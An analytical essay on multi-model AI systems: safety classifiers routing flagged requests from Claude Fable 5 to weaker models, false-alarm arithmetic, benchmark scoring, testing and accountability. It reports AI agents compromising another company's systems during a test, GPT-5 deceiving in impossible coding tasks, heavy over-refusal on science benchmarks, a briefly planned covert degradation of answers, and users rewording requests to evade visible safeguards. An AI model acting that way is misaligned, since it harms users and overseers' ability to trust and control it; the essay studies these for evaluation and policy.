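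Claude shows a notice when it switches and labels the reply with the name of the model that wrote it. It then stays on the Opus model for the rest of the conversation unless the user changes back. ChatGPT's switch, by contrast, was temporary and gave no notice. A false alarm in Claude can affect many later messages, but the user knows about the switch. The flagged message also stays in the conversation after the user returns to Fable, so it can trigger another switch. Users can turn off automatic switching, and a flagged request then pauses the conversation until they decide what to do.

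In Anthropic's programming interface (API) for Claude, by contrast, a flagged request returns a refusal unless the developer has set up a fallback to another model. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explains that at the June launch, developers had to set this up separately for every request. If an app's "retry" button built its own request without the setting, a flagged retry would be refused even if the rest of the app used the fallback.

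Switching is more complicated with agents because, if one sub-agent triggers a classifier, only that sub-agent moves to Opus and the others stay on Fable. A weaker model may then be reading documents for a stronger one, an arrangement that caused many errors in Wang and Mannby's experiments.

A classifier can also stop Fable partway through an answer. With Anthropic's built-in fallback, Opus 4.8 then continues from the text Fable has already written, and the API marks where Opus takes over. If the classifier blocks the request before Fable writes anything, the API adds no mark, but the usage record lists the fallback model in either case. Bricken and colleagues warn developers to check that record, because software that logs only the requested model will record Opus's answers as Fable's.

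### False alarms among a million requests

Most people whose requests are switched will usually have done nothing wrong, even if the classifier is good. Suppose an assistant receives a million requests, 1,000 of them dangerous, and the classifier catches 95% of the dangerous requests and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones. It would flag 950 dangerous requests and 19,980 harmless ones.

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
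|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged and switched | 950 | 19,980 | 20,930 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 979,020 | 979,070 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 4.5% of the switched requests (950 out of 20,930) are dangerous. The other 95.5% are false alarms, because harmless requests outnumber dangerous ones 999 to 1.

Real cases make up an even smaller share of switched messages when the risk is rarer. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages, or 100 in a million, contained possible signs of psychosis or mania. A classifier with the same error rates would catch 95 of these and wrongly flag 19,998 other messages, so only about one switched message in 210 would be a real case. OpenAI compares this to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones.

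The fallback model therefore has to be useful for the 19,980 harmless requests and safe for the 950 dangerous ones. To see how much each quality matters, suppose the main model answers 90% of harmless requests well and the fallback model answers 75% of them well. Suppose too that the main model gives a harmful answer to 10% of the dangerous requests it receives, and that each of those answers does 10 units of damage. Each harmful answer from the fallback model does only 1 unit, because that model is less capable.

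| What happens to flagged requests | Harmful answers | Units of damage | Harmless flagged requests answered well |
|---|---|---|---|
| The main model answers them anyway | 100 | 1,000 | 17,982 |
| The system refuses them | 5 | 50 | 0 |
| A fallback model with a harm rate of 40% answers them | 385 | 430 | 14,985 |
| A fallback model with a harm rate of 2% answers them | 24 | 69 | 14,985 |

The last three rows include the 50 dangerous requests that the classifier missed. The main model gives harmful answers to five of them, which do 50 units of damage.

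With the careless fallback model, the number of harmful answers nearly quadruples, from 100 to 385, but the damage falls by more than half. The damage falls only because we assume the fallback model's harmful answers are much less damaging. If they did 10 units of damage each, the total would be 3,850, and the company would have done better without the classifier. The careful fallback model does almost as little damage as refusing everything, and about 15,000 people with harmless requests still get a good answer.

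A company can justify switching to a less capable model by arguing that it can't do much damage, but only if that is true of the requests being switched. A model too weak to help find a new flaw in a browser may still be able to write a convincing phishing email. The model ChatGPT switches to has to be safer than the original, because a bad answer to a suicidal person is no less harmful when a weaker model writes it.

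### The August 2026 biology update

Fable's biology classifier was at first so broad that it was bound to flag harmless requests. On August 7, 2026, Anthropic announced a replacement that had cut biology-related fallbacks to another model by about 85% in testing (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*).

Anthropic first rewrote the classifier's "constitution", its rules for what to flag and what to allow. The new rules describe harmless uses in detail, and experts inside and outside the company commented on them. Anthropic then used the rules to create new training data, retrained the classifier on it and checked the result. Fable can now answer many more everyday questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology, and help doctors and nurses with more of their clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5.

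The announcement doesn't say how many dangerous requests the new classifier misses, or how many the old one missed. Anthropic says only that it verified the classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. The 85% figure doesn't measure missed requests because it counts all switches, justified or not.

Suppose a new classifier wrongly flags only 0.3% of the harmless requests among the million above, 85% fewer than before. If it still catches 950 of the 1,000 dangerous requests, it switches 3,947 requests in total, and 24% of them are dangerous. If it catches only 800, it switches 3,797. The total number of switches falls by almost the same amount in both cases, 81% and 82%, but the second classifier lets 200 dangerous requests reach the strongest model, four times as many as the first.

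A company can reduce false alarms by raising the classifier's threshold, which usually means missing more dangerous requests, or by making the classifier better at telling dangerous requests from harmless ones, which need not increase misses. Anthropic says its classifier has become better at making subtle distinctions, and the work it describes makes this plausible. Without a miss rate, outsiders can't tell how much of the 85% reduction came from a better classifier and how much from a higher threshold. Anthropic has good reason to withhold test details that people might misuse, but it could publish an overall miss rate without revealing much.

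Anthropic's billing policy also gives some indirect evidence about false alarms. Anthropic now charges API customers when a biology, distillation or language-model-development classifier blocks a request before Fable has written anything, but not when the cybersecurity classifier does. It explains that its false-positive rates were lowest in the categories it charges for, as of September 2026. People who do ordinary security work are therefore probably more likely to have a harmless request flagged than people who ask about biology.

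### Cybersecurity requests at OpenAI

OpenAI has also switched flagged cybersecurity requests to a weaker model, although it now relies more on extra checks and blocking. It began doing this in February 2026 with the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Sam Altman said this was the first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for severe risks (Fortune, 2026). Classifiers looked for suspicious activity and sent high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, a model less capable at hacking, according to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*. Users could get GPT-5.3-Codex back by verifying their identity. At first, users saw a notice of the switch only in a test version of OpenAI's command-line tool, though OpenAI said other versions would follow within days.

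OpenAI changed the procedure for GPT-5.6, saying that a flagged request would wait while another automated check ran. If the answer passed, the same model continued. If it failed, the user saw none of it. A user who didn't want to wait could retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a weaker model. OpenAI promised that this control would never switch models without telling the user. An account with many flagged requests could temporarily face the extra check on every request, including those unrelated to cybersecurity or biology.

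The retry option was partly a response to stricter limits. OpenAI reported that the safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol blocked about ten times as much potentially harmful cyber activity as those on earlier models, and that this caused problems for harmless users. A later version of OpenAI's help page, *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, no longer mentions retrying with another model. It describes only the check, after which the answer may continue or may not appear.

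API customers can face more severe consequences. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says that a customer can temporarily lose access to the model if suspicious activity exceeds a certain level. If the customer hasn't given each of its users a separate identifier, the whole organization can lose access because of one user's activity.

OpenAI hasn't completely abandoned fallback. In November 2026, its troubleshooting advice for Daybreak, its program for verified security workers, still listed a notice that the system had routed a user's request to a fallback model. But OpenAI no longer describes fallback as the usual result of a flag, whereas Anthropic does for Claude's apps.

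OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of cyber requests from accounts that OpenAI considers high-risk. This avoids the problems of handing a conversation to another model, but users wrongly classed as high-risk may get more refusals in all their security work.

### Fallback, refusal and holding a model back

Anthropic's main argument for fallback is that an answer from Opus is "a far better experience than an outright refusal". The worked example supports this, because refusing would leave 19,980 people without an answer to a harmless request. Fallback also makes it easier for a company to set a low threshold, which flags more borderline requests and so misses fewer dangerous ones, because a false alarm only leads to a somewhat weaker answer.

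The advantage of refusal is that no model helps with the 950 dangerous requests. The company also doesn't have to estimate what the weaker model can do, an estimate that can become outdated when it replaces its models. Fallback models are also getting stronger. Anthropic replaced Opus 4.8 with the more capable Opus 5 for biology requests, so people with flagged requests now get more help than they did in June, whether their purpose is good or bad.

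Anthropic now refuses one category of request that it used to reroute. At launch, requests that looked like distillation went to Opus 4.8, but Claude now blocks attempts to extract its reasoning. Anthropic doesn't explain the change, but one likely reason is that an Opus model's reasoning is also worth copying, so a fallback would give the person much of what they wanted.

OpenAI's extra check is a compromise between the two. In the example, suppose a slower, more careful check clears 80% of the false alarms but also clears 5% of the dangerous requests that the first classifier caught. About 16,000 harmless users then get the strongest model's answer after a delay, and about 4,000 get no answer. Roughly 48 more dangerous requests reach the strongest model, nearly doubling the 50 that the first classifier missed. Whether this is better than fallback depends mostly on how much harm the people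 behind those 48 requests could do with the strongest model's help.

Anthropic considered holding Fable back, which would have meant not releasing it or releasing it only to people the company had checked. Anthropic says that waiting for a more precise biology classifier would have delayed the public release by weeks or months, leaving programmers and office workers without a better model because of a risk in biology. Fallback let Anthropic withhold the model from biology while releasing it for other fields.

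In early August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra and would slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). It released Astra on September 3 but still limited access to the model's most advanced cyber skills.

The best reason for delay is that it gives the company time to improve the model itself. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that, in a test of disguised cyber requests, Astra refused 91.5% of those that were forbidden, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that refuses more reliably is safer even when the classifier misses a request. Slowing development can also reduce the danger that a model attacks other systems without anyone asking it to, which switching user requests does not address. In 2026, OpenAI paused some of its training for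 two weeks after its agents compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face, while taking a cybersecurity test.

Delaying or restricting access to a model also harms people. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that the limits on Astra would stop some agencies and businesses from finding and fixing their own weaknesses. In November, OpenAI released *GPT‑6 Cyber*, a model for finding and fixing security flaws, only to approved customers. In *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, O'Shei (2026) calls this a practical response but argues that it mainly protects large companies. The volunteers who maintain the free software these companies use may not qualify for access, and they will still have to cope when similar models become widely available.

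Fallback doesn't solve that problem either, because a volunteer who asks Fable to test an exploit gets a response from Opus 4.8 instead. But the volunteer can still use Fable for everything else, including routine security work that the classifier doesn't flag.

Fallback to a well-protected model seems the best of these policies for most flagged requests, except when the harm is so severe that one useful answer could cause a catastrophe. Fallback and refusal both leave the 50 missed requests in the example with the strongest model, where only its own refusals can prevent a harmful answer. If a company doesn't know how many such requests its classifier misses, the case for holding the model back is much stronger, even though nearly everyone who has to wait is harmless.

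## Testing a system when different models answer

A score for a multi-model system can describe one of its models, its router, or the service that users receive. These scores can differ widely, so a tester has to decide first which one to measure. Someone who wants to know what a stolen model could do needs to test it alone, without its classifiers. A hospital choosing an assistant needs to test the service, including any answers from a fallback model.

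Several organizations tested Claude Fable 5 when it launched in June 2026. They tested it in different ways, and some of their scores for the same product differed by almost 40 points.

### What the scores for Claude Fable 5 measured

Most evaluators used the API, which refused flagged requests unless the evaluator had turned on fallback to Claude Opus 4.8. They couldn't test Fable without its classifiers, because Mythos 5 wasn't public. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, each evaluator therefore chose between measuring Fable alone as far as possible and measuring the product with its refusals and fallbacks.

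Artificial Analysis (2026) ran its Intelligence Index, a combination of ten tests, on Fable with fallback on. Opus 4.8 answered about 8% of the tasks, most of them science questions. The index score of 64.9, the highest of any model at the time, includes Opus's answers, so it measures the service with fallback on, not what Fable would have scored without its classifiers. If a test has 100 questions and the system diverts 8 of them to Opus, which gets 6 right, Fable could have scored anything from 6 points lower to 2 points higher by answering all 100 itself.

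Vals AI, another evaluator, published two sets of scores, one that included Opus's fallback answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score was 93.18% with fallback (second place) and 55.56% without it (94th place).

If both scores come from the same run, Fable refused between 37.62% and 44.44% of the questions. Opus must have supplied the extra 37.62% of correct answers on questions Fable refused, and Fable can't have refused more than 44.44% because it answered 55.56% correctly itself. Its accuracy on the questions it did answer was therefore between 89% and 100%. The low score is the share of correct answers a developer would get without setting up fallback, and doesn't mean that Fable is bad at science.

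A third option is to leave refused questions out of the calculation. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports medical scores both with refusals counted as failures and with refusals left out. In the table, a dash marks a figure missing from the evaluators' results above.

| Test | Fallback answers included | Refusals counted as failures | Refusals left out | Opus 4.8 alone |
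|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vals Index (overall) | 75.14% | 74.92% | – | – |
| GPQA Diamond | 93.18% | 55.56% | – | – |
| MedQA | – | 79.7% | 96.6% | 95.0% |
| PubMedQA | – | 65.0% | 81.3% | 75.2% |
| MedXpertQA (text) | – | 57.7% | 66.1% | 52.7% |

Fable scored 96.6% on the MedQA questions it answered, about 83% of the test, while Opus 4.8 scored 95.0% on nearly the whole test. If refusals count as failures, Fable does much worse than Opus. If Fable tended to refuse harder questions, leaving them out raised its score. A fairer comparison would score Opus on the same questions that Fable answered. On another test, Fable refused 1,115 of 1,122 items, so a score based on the remaining seven would be meaningless.

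*DISCERN* (2026), a test of whether AI agents can work like scientists, gives Fable no overall score for this reason. It reports how many tasks Fable completed and its score on them, and warns that the tasks Fable refused may differ from the rest even if a statistical test finds no clear difference. It also reports a routed score, which uses Fable's results on the tasks it completed and Opus 5's results on the others. Opus starts each of those tasks from the beginning, so the routed score doesn't reflect the difficulties of taking over work that Fable has begun.

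The share of tasks diverted depends heavily on the test. Fable refused nearly all of Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions, but Endor Labs, a security company, saw no policy blocks on 200 security-related programming tasks. On ProgramBench, a programming test, the fallback rate was 100%, so any score reported for Fable would have been Opus's. Anthropic's figure of less than 5% is based on sessions with ordinary users, who ask far fewer graduate-level science questions than evaluators do.

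### The unexplained figures in Agents' Last Exam

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on long professional tasks, such as choosing between two readers' marks on chest X-rays. The evaluators ran Fable in Claude Code, where Opus 4.8 could automatically take over in the middle of a task. Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log event, not in the answer, so the evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had done the work.

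The Batch's article reports a pass rate of 22.8% on tasks that Fable did alone, 17.6% on diverted tasks and 22.0% overall. If x is the share of tasks diverted, these three figures imply that

22.8 × (1 − x) + 17.6 × x = 22.0

so x is about 15%. But the same article says that Fable refused about 35% of the tasks. With 35% diverted, the overall pass rate would have been 21.0%.

The evaluators' paper confirms the 22.0% but doesn't give the share of tasks diverted. The public test had 152 tasks, and no whole number of passes gives 22.0% (33 passes would be 21.7% and 34 would be 22.4%). The overall rate must therefore average repeated runs of at least some tasks. The paper says some of the agents were run repeatedly.

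The other two rates could come from a single run. If they do, the only split of the 152 tasks that produces both is 23 passes out of 101 undiverted tasks and 9 out of 51 diverted ones. The system would then have diverted 34% of tasks, close to the reported 35%, and its overall pass rate would have been 21.1%. The most likely explanation is therefore that the 35% is roughly right and the reported overall rate comes from a different set of runs. This inference relies on rounded figures, and the discrepancy remains unresolved without a published count.

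The gap between 22.8% and 17.6% also doesn't measure how much the switch lowered performance. The diverted tasks were mostly scientific and may have been harder for any model. There were also only about 50 of them, so the difference could easily be due to chance. To isolate the effect of switching, a tester would have to run the same tasks with the classifiers on and off.

### What system cards test

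Developers publish a system card alongside a major model that describes the model's abilities and risks. When a product contains several models, readers need to check which one each result applies to.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 describes the product as one system with a router, but it reports test results on banned content, jailbreaks, factual errors and deception for individual models, mostly gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main. On jailbreak prompts about nonviolent crime, gpt-5-thinking gave unsafe answers 0.5% of the time and gpt-5-main 6.6%. The routed product's rate depends on how the router divides those prompts between the models. It would be 1.7% if a fifth went to gpt-5-main and the rest to gpt-5-thinking, and 5.4% if four fifths went to gpt-5-main.

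Some results cover only one of the models a user might get. In coding tasks with an obstacle the model couldn't overcome, gpt-5-thinking was deceptive 17% of the time, compared with 47% for the older o3. The card's table gives no figure for gpt-5-main. The smaller models that took over after a user hit a usage limit could also be much weaker. Without web access, gpt-5-thinking answered 55% of SimpleQA's factual questions correctly, while gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly.

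OpenAI didn't repeat its safety tests for gpt-5-thinking-pro, which is gpt-5-thinking with more computing done in parallel. It considered the gpt-5-thinking results a strong guide, which is reasonable because both use the same model. The same reasoning wouldn't work for gpt-5-main and gpt-5-thinking, because their jailbreak results differ more than tenfold.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 separates the model from the product more clearly, labeling which one each test used. Some tests use Mythos 5 to measure what the underlying model can do, and others use Fable 5 with its safeguards to measure what the public gets. The card also summarizes Fable 5's abilities as close to Mythos 5's when the classifiers don't trigger and close to Opus 4.8's when they do.

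Anthropic applied its alignment assessment of Mythos 5 to Fable. The assessment looked for behavior such as deceiving users or helping them misuse the model, and found a low level of it in Mythos 5. In its launch announcement, Anthropic reasoned that Fable's alignment "will be similar" because it is the same underlying model.

This inference is sound for the answers that Fable writes itself. It is also reasonable for the answers that Opus 4.8 writes after a fallback, because Anthropic had found a similar level of misaligned behavior in Opus 4.8. But testing the two models separately doesn't establish what happens when one takes over from the other, for example whether Opus would finish a risky agent task that Fable had started. The system card also has a section on investigations of Fable with its safeguards on, so Anthropic didn't rely on the inference alone.

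### Failures on rarely used routes

A test of the whole service can miss a serious failure if few requests take the affected route. For example, in *Runtime Burden Allocation for Structured LLM Routing in Agentic Expert Systems*, Zhou and Chan (2026) tested 48 versions of a router that sorts requests into four routes, for chat, tasks, software development and documents. Each version handled 324 requests.

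A language model did the sorting. In the standard versions, it wrote out a full record of its decision for the rest of the system to read. In a cheaper version, it wrote a short code, which ordinary software expanded into the full record. With Google's Gemini as the language model, the short code cut the number of tokens by almost two thirds, with these effects on accuracy:

| Requests | Full record | Short code |
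|---|---|---|
| All | 86.11% | 62.96% |
| Chat | 88.89% | 88.89% |
| Software development | 88.89% | 40.74% |

More than half of the software requests were misrouted, while chat requests were unaffected. With Meta's Llama, the short code reduced accuracy on software requests to zero.

The overall figure in this study still fell noticeably because the test contained many requests for the affected routes, but real traffic may contain fewer. If 95% of an assistant's requests were chat and 5% were software development, the change to the short code would lower average accuracy only from 88.9% to 86.5%. An operator who saw only the average might accept that drop in exchange for a cheaper router.

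The four routes in this study led to parts of one application, not to separately trained models. The researchers used a small set of prompts and measured routing errors rather than harm. But the same arithmetic applies to a pool that includes a rarely used medical or chemistry specialist model.

Random samples of traffic are a poor way to test such a specialist. Suppose 1% of requests reach it, and an operator checks 1,000 answers picked at random. About ten will be the specialist's. If none of the ten is harmful, the highest harm rate p that remains plausible, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the one for which

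(1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05

which gives a p of about 26%. The operator has therefore learned very little. Sending 300 requests directly to the specialist, with no harmful answers, would bring the limit down to 1%. Operators should give each route its own quota of test requests, report each result separately, and only then combine them in proportion to expected traffic.

### The tests a system needs

No single test covers all of these failures, so an operator needs several. Each should run with the same instructions, filters and settings as the live product, unless the table says otherwise.

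| What to test | How to test it | What it can find |
|---|---|---|
| Each model alone | Send the full set of safety tests directly to every model, including the fallback models | A specialist that is unsafe outside its own field |
| The router and classifiers | Send harmful requests, harmless ones that sound dangerous, and kinds absent from the tuning data, then count where they go | Harmful requests that reach a weak model, and false alarms |
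| Hand-overs | Start conversations and agent tasks with one model and finish them with another | Lost limits, inherited mistakes and harmful answers that a second model completes |
| The whole service | Use the product as a customer would, including repeated attempts at the same request | Failures that appear only when the parts work together |

An operator can predict the harm rate of the whole service by combining the first two rows of results, using the weighted average described earlier, and then check the prediction against the measured rate. If the prediction is 3% and the measured rate is 8%, either the tests of the parts used unrepresentative requests or the parts behave differently together, as the GPT-4o teams did in Hagag and colleagues' experiments. A close match is reassuring only for the kinds of request in the test.

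Testing switches between models can take a lot of work, since a pool of 40 models has 1,560 possible switches from one model to another. Most routers will never use most of these, so an operator can use the traffic logs and routing rules to list the ones that can happen. Switches after a safety flag deserve the most attention because the conversation already contains something risky. Both the switch away from the main model and the switch back need testing.

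For every test request, evaluators should also record the model requested, the model or models that answered, any refusal, and the versions of the router and classifiers. Without this information, they can't tell whether a new result comes from a new model or a new rule.

### Scoring the system as one model

vLLM proposes that evaluators treat a mixture of models as one model and score it from end to end. In its view, benchmark results for the separate models are only inputs to the evaluation. A versioned scorecard would report safety and privacy as well as speed, cost and energy use. It would also measure "routing regret", which is how much worse the router's choices are than the best available ones, and how well the system recovers from failures. Testers would deliberately take providers offline, change the mix of requests and make models disagree.

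vLLM also proposes a strict test of whether combining models is worthwhile. The system should be compared with the best fixed model while both use the same amount of computation. Otherwise a system that calls five models for each question might win only because it does five times the work. vLLM wants evaluators to report the number of calls, tokens, cost, delay and energy, and to publish cases where combining models doesn't help.

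This is a good way to measure what ordinary users get, and the stress tests would cover failures that most benchmarks miss. But it's not enough for safety, because a single score for the system can hide how badly its weakest model performs. The published results therefore still need to include a score for each model.

The proposal is also less developed for safety than for cost and speed. vLLM plans to offer several versions of a system under different names and says each needs its own test. It explains what to test in the versions built for speed, low cost and high quality, but not in "secu", the version meant to enforce rules on jailbreaks and personal data before any model runs. The post describes a plan and reports no results from using it yet.

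Under the plan, vLLM would store a "resolution lock" that lists the exact version of every component, and the record of each run would refer to that lock. This would help with the problem of changing products, because a tester could tie a score to one particular combination of versions. For a closed model owned by another company, though, the lock can only record what the provider reveals, and the provider can still change the model.

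### Retesting after a change

Fable's history shows how quickly a result can become outdated. Two days after the launch, Anthropic revised the system card because it had changed how the safeguard on language-model development worked. It later suspended access to Fable and Mythos, then restored it with additional safeguards.

Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) tested the original release on software engineering tasks, and the company repeated the test after the model returned.

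| APEX-SWE tasks | June release | After the return |
|---|---|---|
| All | 65.5% | 54.8% |
| Building and connecting systems | 61.3% | 59.3% |
| Finding faults from a running system's data | 69.7% | 50.3% |

Mercor attributes the loss to the added safeguards. Nearly all of it was on tasks that involved finding faults, which can look like probing a system for weaknesses. On a separate test of office work by agents, Fable's results barely changed. Customers who used Fable to build software would hardly have noticed the update, but those who used it to diagnose failures would have had a much worse product under the same name. Even so, Fable remained 9.5 points ahead of Opus 4.8.

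Small changes to rules need testing too. Anthropic gave Opus 5 the same cybersecurity safeguards as Fable 5, except for a looser rule on vulnerabilities in source code. Test results for Fable 5's safeguards therefore don't fully apply to Opus 5.

Which tests to repeat depends on what changed. A new threshold or classifier doesn't alter any model's weights, so the operator can keep the results for the separate models and repeat only the tests of the router, the hand-overs and the whole service. A new or retrained model needs those tests too, plus the full set of safety tests on the model by itself. A price change can alter where requests go, so the router needs to be tested again. The operator may not know when a closed provider has updated a model without notice, which is a reason to run a small fixed set of tests every day.

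The comparison works only if the test stays the same. Artificial Analysis scored Fable with fallback at 64.9 in June, but the later *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives it 60. The index had gone from ten tests to nine in the meantime, so the lower score doesn't show that Fable got worse. Agents' Last Exam has changed too, and version 1.1 has 122 public tasks according to Snorkel AI, down from 152. Evaluators who want to track a system over time need to keep running the old version of a test alongside the new one.

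Evaluators also need access that allows repeated testing. In June, the ARC Prize Foundation refused to run its private reasoning tests on Fable because Anthropic required all users to let it keep their prompts and outputs for 30 days. The foundation had good reason to refuse, since its test depends on secret questions, but customers had one fewer independent check as a result.

### Detecting a switch from outside

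Most of these tests depend on the operator revealing which model answered. If the operator doesn't, an outsider can ask the chatbot, but the reply is weak evidence because models can be wrong about which model they are and operators can instruct them to give a particular name.

Comparing answers statistically is more reliable. In the method from Gao, Liang and Guestrin's *Model Equality Testing* (2024), a tester sends the same prompts many times to the service and to a copy of the model known to be genuine, then checks whether the two sets could plausibly come from the same source. The researchers tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave answers measurably different from the original model's. That doesn't prove those companies used a different model, since compressing a model to save memory can also change its answers.

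The method is much weaker when a service sends only some requests to a different model. Suppose Fable, asked to name a color, answers "blue" 60% of the time and Opus does so 20% of the time. If the service secretly sends every request to Opus, about 11 replies are usually enough for a tester to notice. If it sends a random 8%, the share of "blue" falls only to 56.8%, and the tester needs about 1,850 replies. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), Cai, Shi and colleagues found that random switching is hard to detect from text alone.

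Safety switches are triggered by particular subjects, so they are easier to find than random switches if the tester knows what those subjects are. Questions about colors, however many, would never reveal a switch that happens only for virology. The tester has to send prompts on the sensitive subjects and compare the replies with genuine answers from each model to similar prompts. For a model like Fable, outsiders can't get genuine answers to flagged prompts because the classifiers block them, but they can check whether the replies match those of Opus, which is available separately.

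Cai and colleagues found that the probabilities a model assigns to its words are stronger evidence of which model is running than the words themselves, but many providers don't reveal them. They also considered secure hardware that can certify which model is running. In a multi-model system, the certificate would have to cover the router as well, or it would prove only that the right model was available, not that it wrote the answer.

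## Who is answerable for an answer from a system of models

Knowing which model wrote an answer doesn't settle who is responsible for it. Suppose a pharmacy chain sells a health assistant under its own name. A user who claims to be a nurse asks how to secretly give an elderly relative a sedative. The assistant names a drug, a dose and a way to hide it.

Four companies contributed to this answer, and none of them trained a model on anything harmful. One trained a general aligned model, which refuses the request when tested alone, and published its weights. Another fine-tuned that model on harmless medical conversations and sells the result as a medical specialist. A third runs the router, which correctly identified the query as medical and sent it to the specialist. The fourth is the pharmacy, which bought the service and sells it to the public.

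| Company | What it could have known | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Maker of the general model | That fine-tuning often weakens refusals, but not who would fine-tune this model or how | Warned buyers and published safety tests for them to repeat |
| Maker of the specialist | Whether its model still refused, by testing it before and after training | Repaired the model, or disclosed the test results |
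| Router operator | Where dangerous medical requests go, by sending known ones through the router | Put a safety classifier first, or removed the specialist |
| Pharmacy | How the whole service handles such requests, by testing it as a customer would | Demanded test results from its suppliers, or delayed the launch |

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) proposes dividing responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent the harm. By that standard, the specialist's maker and the router operator are most at fault, because each could have found the problem with a simple test and fixed it. The general model's maker is least at fault. The pharmacy should still answer to the people harmed, since it is the only company they dealt with, and it can then make claims against its suppliers.

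Different facts would change this division of blame. If the specialist's maker had told the router operator that the model answered 60% of dangerous requests, the router operator would bear most of the blame for using it without safeguards.

The pharmacy may have a partial excuse. The same paper explains that a company at the end of the chain may not learn of a risk because its suppliers keep it confidential or don't know about it themselves. The risk may also come from how the parts interact, in which case nobody could have seen it before the service was in use.

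### The problem of many hands

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this kind of difficulty the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard to hold any of them responsible for it. The usual responses were to blame whoever was in charge or to blame everyone together. Thompson thought both distorted the idea of responsibility, and he preferred to judge each person separately.

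In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) applies two tests to each person. The person's act or failure to act must have helped cause the outcome, and the person must not have acted in ignorance or under compulsion. He then examines the excuses people give, all of which could come up in the pharmacy case.

The router operator might argue that any other router would also have picked the medical specialist. Thompson replies that if "someone else would have done it" excuses one person, it excuses everyone else too, and nobody is responsible.

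The specialist's maker might plead ignorance. Thompson accepts this only if the ignorance was neither deliberate nor negligent. Ignorance is no excuse if the maker should have known that failures of this kind were likely, even if it didn't foresee this particular answer. Researchers have been publishing evidence since 2023 that fine-tuning on harmless data weakens refusals.

The pharmacy might say it had no choice because every supplier offered something similar. Thompson would ask what alternatives it had. For example, it could have blocked questions about doses until it had tested the service.

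It is particularly easy to blame the wrong party in computing. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) quotes an earlier observation that the most obvious cause of a mishap is often not where the decision behind it was made. When a specialist model writes a harmful answer, for example, an engineer at the router company may have made the decision that mattered by removing a slow safety check. Splitting a system into modules adds to the problem. According to *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), companies in the supply chain tend to take responsibility only for the component they control. The router operator could truthfully report that its router had sorted the query correctly.

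Thompson admits that judging people one by one has a limit, because the harm can be much greater than all the individual faults put together. He proposes appointing people in advance to oversee how an organization is set up and to change it when necessary. If they neglect this, it is clear whom to blame. They have to be independent and well informed, but these requirements conflict because the people who know an organization best usually depend on it.

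In a multi-model system, this could mean one named person must approve every change to the pool, the routing rules and the classifiers. That person shouldn't earn a bonus for cutting the cost per query.

### Claude Fable's hidden limits

People need to know how a system produced an answer before they can divide responsibility for it. Briefly in June 2026, Anthropic had a safeguard that would have made it impossible to find this out for some requests.

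When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, most of its safeguards passed flagged requests to another model and told the user. But the system card said that Fable would still answer requests about developing the most advanced language models, only less effectively and without the user knowing. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) preserves the original wording, which Anthropic has since removed.

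According to the card, Anthropic could apply the limits by altering the prompt, adding a steering vector (a pattern that shifts the model's internal activity in a chosen direction), or using a small set of extra trained weights. Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

Researchers objected within hours, and *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) collected their reactions. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access "in an under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, thought the "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolies. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others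 who tried to do the same. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, feared the limits would hold back AI work on cancer and Alzheimer's disease.

By June 10, Anthropic had backed down, and a spokesperson told Goldman, "We made the wrong tradeoff, and we apologize for not getting the balance right." Anthropic revised the system card on June 11. Flagged requests about AI development would now get the same visible treatment as those about cybersecurity and biology.

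Anthropic argued separately for having limits and for hiding them. It wanted limits because Fable might help other companies build equally dangerous models without equally good safeguards. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but it most wanted to stop the companies most willing to break that rule. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, considered this legitimate even if part of the motive was commercial, but called the original version a serious mistake.

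Anthropic explained why it had hidden the safeguard in a statement quoted by Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. People can probe a visible safeguard by rewording a request until the notice stops appearing, and they learn a little about the classifier with each attempt. A visible safeguard therefore has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic said a hidden safeguard could be narrower, so it could release Fable sooner and with very few false positives. It warned Goldman that users might see more false positives as it refined the classifiers.

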